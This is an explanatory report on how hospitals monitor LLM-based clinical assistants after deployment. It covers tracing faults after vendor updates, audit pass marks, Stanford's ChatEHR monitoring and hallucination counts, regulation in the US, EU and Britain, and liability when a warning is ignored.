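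Next, the clinic looks for patients who have already received bad advice. If the vendor's update took effect six weeks before the alarm, the assistant has made about 15,000 recommendations since then, including 900 for the suspect drugs. Reviewing all 900 would take 90 hours, so software should first list the patients whose latest eGFR is below 30. The clinic can find these patients only if it kept a log of the assistant's recommendations, and it needs the vendor to supply the time of the update. Other clinics probably have the same fault, and only the vendor knows who they are. The clinic should warn the vendor at this stage and file any incident report the law requires.

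Two comparisons narrow down the cause. Staff can run stored cases through the assistant again and compare the new answers with the old ones. They need to run each case several times because an LLM's answers vary between runs. If the answers are worse on identical inputs, the model or its instructions have changed. Staff can also extract the same patients' data from the record again. If the data differ from the stored copy, the fault is in the data feed, as it was with the Mayo Clinic's troponin code. If neither comparison finds a difference, the patients, the guideline or the way clinicians use the assistant may have changed.

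The possible repairs depend on the cause of the problem and how dangerous it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal. For an LLM, the quickest repair is often to return to the previous version, if the vendor still offers it.

The clinic then needs a pass mark for the retest. It could review 300 cases and allow up to four serious errors. A repaired assistant with its normal 1% error rate would pass about 82% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would pass about 5% of the time. This rule is better than requiring no serious errors in 99 cases, which would rule out a 3% error rate with 95% confidence but would fail an assistant with a 1% rate 63% of the time. The test should also include extra cases of the kind that failed, because 300 random cases would contain only about 18 recommendations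 for the suspect drugs.

The people who decide when to restart the assistant should not be the ones who lose money while it is off. They can bring it back in stages, first with a physician approving each recommendation for the suspect drugs and then with a larger audit than usual. If full physician review resumes automatically after serious harm, as in Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, no one has to debate whether to act.

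### Why a hospital may not know that the model has changed

A hospital often buys an assistant from a vendor that pays to use another company's LLM. That company can replace the model, and the vendor can rewrite the instructions sent with each request, change the guideline library or adjust the alert threshold. Any of these changes can alter the advice, but the screen looks the same to the physician.

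*Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025), a talk by a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, contrasts LLMs with older risk models. A hospital that trains and runs its own risk model decides when to update it, but the developers of the leading LLMs update and retire them on their own schedule. Hospitals therefore have to watch for changes in the model as well as in patients and clinicians. When OpenAI released GPT-5, Stanford was using older models that were due to lose support within a couple of months, so it had to test possible replacements whether or not the old models were working well.

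Vendors have some reasons not to disclose everything. Instructions and training data can be trade secrets, and a company that makes small changes every week would have to send its customers a lot of notices if it reported them all. But a hospital can investigate an alarm without seeing the instructions. It needs outputs labeled with a version number that changes whenever any part of the system does, advance notice of important changes, and access to the old version while it tests the new one. It can ask for these in the contract, although a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

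Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose more before purchase. He told buyers, "There can't be any black boxes," and compared the information he wants to a nutrition label. Such a label would help a hospital judge whether the patients the product was tested on resembled its own, but it would need updating whenever the product changed.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes HTI-1, a US federal rule that requires transparency about predictive decision support in certified health software. A later proposal, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including some on clinical decision support, according to ECRI, which responded to the proposal in February 2026.

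Even without the vendor's help, a hospital can send the assistant the same test cases every week. A sudden shift in the answers suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show what. The hospital should keep the cases private, because a vendor that knew them could make sure its product passed.

### Stanford's framework and ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care has published more than most hospitals about how it responds to monitoring. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework, which covers system integrity (whether the software runs), performance (whether its output is right) and impact (whether it benefits patients and clinicians). Each AI system has a plan that specifies the measures, how often staff review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do. The framework is meant to help the hospital decide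 which systems to update, modify or shut down.

The best-documented example is ChatEHR, which Stanford built to let LLMs read a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its chat window in the electronic record, where clinicians can ask questions about a patient, and its seven automations, which apply fixed instructions to many records. The automations can, for example, find patients who may be suitable for hospice care or may have an infection after surgery.

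| What Stanford monitors | Measures for the automations | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Failed requests, response times, number of records processed | Few errors in over 7,500 jobs |
| Performance | Whether clinicians agree with the output | 81% agreement for hospice, 77.9% for shared care of surgical patients |
| Impact | Whether staff act on the output | Referral of 20% of confirmed hospice candidates; visits to 50% of confirmed surgical patients |

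The right target for agreement between reviewers and the automation depends on the task. For surgical infections, Stanford aims for reviewers to confirm only 10% of flagged cases, because the automation is supposed to catch nearly every infection and leave reviewers to rule out the false alarms. The hospital has no performance figure for the automation that looks for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, because that automation went live before staff were consistently recording feedback.

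How often clinicians agree with an automation's flags does not show how many suitable patients it misses. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the hospice automation screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. Suppose it flags 30 patients and clinicians agree with 24. If another 16 suitable patients are among the 570 it did not flag, agreement is 80% but the automation has missed 40% of the suitable patients. Stanford also keeps a test set with clinicians' answers for each automation, which can reveal such misses as long as the test cases still resemble current patients.

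Staff rerun these tests whenever a developer updates or retires an LLM, and use the results to choose a replacement. They also periodically re-extract some of the test patients' data to check whether data retrieval or record-keeping has changed. These are the two comparisons described above for tracing a fault, so Stanford would already have much of the evidence when an alarm came.

The chat window is harder to monitor because clinicians can ask it anything. Shah and colleagues sorted the questions into 849 groups of tasks, and only 10 of the 20 most common tasks matched one in the benchmark that Stanford had used to choose its models. So they instead checked summaries for a known kind of failure, claims that the patient's record did not support. An LLM compared each summary with the record and counted hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

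| Period | Summaries checked | Hallucinations per summary | Inaccuracies per summary | Summaries with at most one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, July 2025 | 447 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 44% |
| After launch, September to December 2025 | 719 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 50% |

The counts include the checking model's own mistakes, and many of the errors may be harmless. In the pilot, typical problems were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions attributed to the wrong person. But a confused laboratory value could lead to a patient with an eGFR of 24 being put on metformin.

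Users' ratings gave little sign of this. About 5% of users provided feedback, and they gave a thumbs-up to 72.6% of the rated answers that summarised a patient's history. Some users may have noticed the errors but still found the summary useful, and others may not have checked. Shah and colleagues warn that people may verify less as they get used to AI-generated text. They suggest tracking how often users open the source documents, which could reveal growing automation bias before it harms anyone.

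Stanford reports that its team presented the pilot results to the hospital's executives in August 2025, and that they approved a wider launch. From September, about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians could use the chat window after watching a training video that stressed the need to verify its answers. By July 2026 the tool had more than 3,400 active users. The executives thus accepted a tool that averaged more than two unsupported claims per summary, on the understanding that clinicians would check them.

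In another case, a monthly report showed that GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was hallucinating much more than the other two models compared. The team recommended retiring it, according to Keyes. Stanford was able to act on the report because it controls which model answers each question. A hospital that buys a finished product would have to persuade the vendor to switch models.

Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said that its top executives sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for reports (Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026)). He also spoke of the need to identify unsuccessful uses quickly and end them. People who can cancel a project are therefore present when the results come in, although they also approved its budget.

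Stanford's experience is a limited model for monitoring treatment advice. Its automations mostly sort records and find candidates for a service, and a clinician or another staff member makes the final decision. Keyes said that nothing was fully automated, so the hospital could collect clinicians' verdicts as part of their normal work. A service like Doctronic's would lose that information once physicians stopped reviewing every case. Stanford also has data scientists in its IT department and researchers nearby, and Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that health systems with fewer resources would find the cost challenging.

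### What other hospitals do

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised maintenance and monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) points out that accounts of hospitals following such advice are much rarer. Its framework combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for an AI agent in live use, on the grounds that complaints and later audits are not enough.

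Conteh and colleagues cite a survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals reported monitoring AI after deployment in 2024. But according to *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing.

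Chance cannot explain the difference. If 58% of deployments had such a mechanism and every study mentioned it, the probability of finding none in 12 would be about one in 30,000. The figures must therefore measure different things. A hospital could truthfully report that it monitors its AI if an engineer checks each morning that the server is running, whereas the review looked for a formal role for clinicians. Researchers who write about building a model may also not describe what the hospital did afterwards, so Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live is too strong.

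Both figures are consistent with most hospitals doing some monitoring but few having clinicians regularly judge whether the output is right. IHI similarly says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. A more useful survey would ask hospitals how many outputs experts reviewed last month and when the hospital last restricted a system because of the results.

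### Legal duties to monitor

Incident-reporting laws set out what companies must do once they learn of harm. A duty to monitor actively goes further by requiring them to look for problems. The table compares the legal position in December 2026.

| | Duty to monitor actively | Treatment of model changes | Examples of what falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty to measure an AI device's accuracy in use; the FDA can require surveillance of particular products | Manufacturer can get planned changes authorised in advance | Exempt decision support for clinicians; general-purpose chatbots |
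| European Union | Device makers must collect data on safety and performance throughout a product's life; the AI Act will add duties | Significant changes need a new assessment | Software without a medical purpose; some tools that hospitals build for their own use |
| Great Britain | Device makers must run a surveillance system for each product | Significant changes need a new assessment for most products above the lowest risk class | Software without a medical purpose |

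In the United States, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after they go on sale, and it can attach conditions to its strictest form of approval. It seldom attaches such conditions to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices take, so their makers generally don't have to draw an audit sample.

A plan for authorised changes comes closer to a duty to monitor. In it, the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, the tests the new version must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The plan binds the manufacturer but doesn't automatically give hospitals the test results.

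The FDA has been gathering ideas for stronger monitoring, but none of the work described here yet requires companies to monitor. In 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and its scientists are developing methods to detect changes in a device's inputs and find the causes of poor performance. Its discussion paper on generative AI, published in August 2026, proposed judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

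The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, which Schabacker described at a conference about two weeks before ECRI (2026) announced it on 3 December. He said ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable or contract value. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that participating hospitals will form an advisory group, and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, a full year of results will not be available before spring 2028.

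The project could fill a gap, because a single hospital sees too few cases to detect a rare fault, and outsiders can't calculate an error rate from incident reports. A hospital could also use a shared dashboard to check whether a rise in its errors was happening elsewhere, which would suggest a fault in the vendor's model rather than in a local data feed. How well this works will depend on which hospitals join. Those that volunteer will probably have better monitoring than average, and perhaps fewer problems.

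EU device law already requires manufacturers to actively gather and analyse performance data. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires a monitoring system for high-risk AI, which includes most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests dividing this work into technical, clinical and organisational monitoring. Technical monitoring includes drift and software updates. Clinical monitoring includes missed diagnoses and how often physicians override the AI, and organisational monitoring includes staff training and uses the manufacturer did not intend.

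The manufacturer cannot observe most of the clinical and organisational facts remotely, so the same article recommends that contracts state who monitors what. The Act also requires hospitals to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. They take effect in August 2027, along with the Act's incident-reporting duty, unless lawmakers adopt the European Commission's proposed one-year delay. Supporters of a delay argue that companies need technical standards before they can comply. A separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, would leave AI in medical devices mainly to device law. Until the Act applies, patients rely on the general device rules, which were not written with LLMs in mind.

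In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require device manufacturers to have a surveillance plan, collect data on how their products perform and write regular reports. NHS organisations in England must also follow DCB0160, a safety standard for health software that requires them to appoint a clinician as safety officer and keep a log of hazards, though this log does not measure an error rate. The standard can cover software that is not legally a device. In September 2025 the device regulator set up a national commission to advise on new rules for healthcare AI. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, who worked on the Kenyan trial. The government has also said it intends to move much medical software out of the lowest risk class, where Babylon's symptom checker had been.

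The largest gap in all three places is that device law generally applies only to products that a company intends for medical use. If a physician pastes a patient's notes into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what to prescribe, the patient faces the same risk as with a medical product, but the chatbot's developer may have no duty to monitor the answers. The American exemption for some decision support software widens the gap by also excluding some products made for medical use.

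Tools that hospitals build themselves are another difficult case. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea. These centres have access to both the model and the patients' records, so they are better placed than a vendor to find errors. But they would also be checking their own work, so the rules would need to include some outside review.

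### How much monitoring to require, and who should pay

Hospitals and companies mostly accept that someone should monitor clinical AI, but disagree about which tools to monitor. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, in response to the FDA's request for comments. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, the association wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources.

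Small hospitals have a strong case against mandatory audits, because an audit of 300 recommendations takes about 30 physician hours a month whatever the size of the service. For a hospital with 10,000 recommendations a month, that is 11 seconds of physician time per recommendation. For one with 500, it is 3.6 minutes, which could be more than the assistant saves. A hospital with ten AI tools would need 300 hours a month to audit them all this thoroughly. If the law required such audits, some small hospitals would stop using AI, including those with the fewest specialists to do the work instead.

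Limiting the duty to high-risk tools would save much of this work, but the risk can be hard to judge in advance. Even a tool that only summarises records can harm a patient if a physician prescribes from a summary with the wrong eGFR. The FDA's two scales help because they are based on what the software does and how much a person checks it. Under them, software that renews blood thinners without prior review would need close monitoring, and a tool that drafts appointment letters would need very little. The Chamber of Commerce supports the two-scale approach but wants the framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would leave out some treatment assistants that score high on the second scale.

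The American Medical Association also favours oversight in proportion to the possible harm, and its policy puts more responsibility on developers and on organisations that require physicians to use AI. This division makes sense for monitoring because a vendor can test each new version once for all its customers, instead of every hospital repeating the same test. Each hospital still has to check for local problems such as a faulty data feed, but it needs fewer reviews to do so if it has the vendor's results.

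Hospitals can also save money by choosing fewer measures. The University of California, San Francisco, asked panels of experts to rate possible measures and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility (UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*). This avoids collecting numbers that nobody uses. But easy measures, such as response times, may displace harder ones, such as the share of serious errors that nobody flagged.

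Small hospitals could pool their audits, as in the earlier example of chest X-rays, or join a shared programme such as ECRI's. A regulator could also require the vendor to pay for an independent audit across a sample of its customers. The vendor would probably pass the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, but large customers would bear more of it than if every hospital had to run its own audit.

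### Who is liable when a warning goes unheeded

Several parties may contribute to the same injury. Suppose the man with an eGFR of 24 develops lactic acidosis after the vendor's update. The vendor released the faulty version, the clinic kept using it after the alarm, and a physician signed the prescription. Conteh and colleagues list unclear accountability as one of the four main gaps in American governance of hospital AI. Existing law applies, but courts have decided few cases about AI treatment advice, so outcomes are hard to predict.

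In the United States, a court would usually judge the physician by what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. The assistant's recommendation does not excuse her from checking a well-known contraindication. If the checker showed her the low eGFR and she dismissed the flag without a reason, the record could be strong evidence against her. A physician who overrides a flag for a good reason should record the reason.

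A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing an unsuitable product or failing to maintain it. If managers saw nine errors in the audit and left the assistant running unchanged for another month, patients injured during that month would have a good argument that the hospital knew of the danger.

The patient could also sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the patient may struggle to prove which part of an LLM was defective or that a safer design was available. The vendor will point out that a physician made the final decision. Federal law blocks many injury claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but generally not claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices are.

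Contracts can shift costs to the hospital by capping what the vendor owes it or requiring it to cover claims that arise from using the software. A patient can still sue the vendor, but the hospital may end up paying for a fault it could not see. The American Medical Association's policy would have developers of autonomous clinical AI accept liability for its failures and carry insurance, since they are best placed to manage the risk. Where an organisation forces physicians to use a system and prevents them from reducing the risk, the policy would make that organisation liable.

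European law is becoming more favourable to patients. A new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If it withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. National laws still govern claims against physicians and hospitals. Britain's main product liability statute dates from 1987, and it remains uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product there.

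Some hospital lawyers may worry that monitoring creates evidence for lawsuits. A hospital would struggle to explain why nobody acted on an audit that found 300 serious errors a month. American law gives some confidentiality to safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not to the underlying medical records. Avoiding the audit is also risky, because a patient can argue that a careful hospital would have done one. This argument becomes more persuasive as monitoring becomes normal practice.

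Good records can also help a hospital defend itself. If its log shows that errors rose on the day of an update, and that staff restricted the assistant within hours of the alarm and then contacted the affected patients, the hospital has evidence that it acted responsibly and a basis for recovering its costs from the vendor. Without a version number on each recommendation, it may be unable to prove that an update caused a patient's injury.
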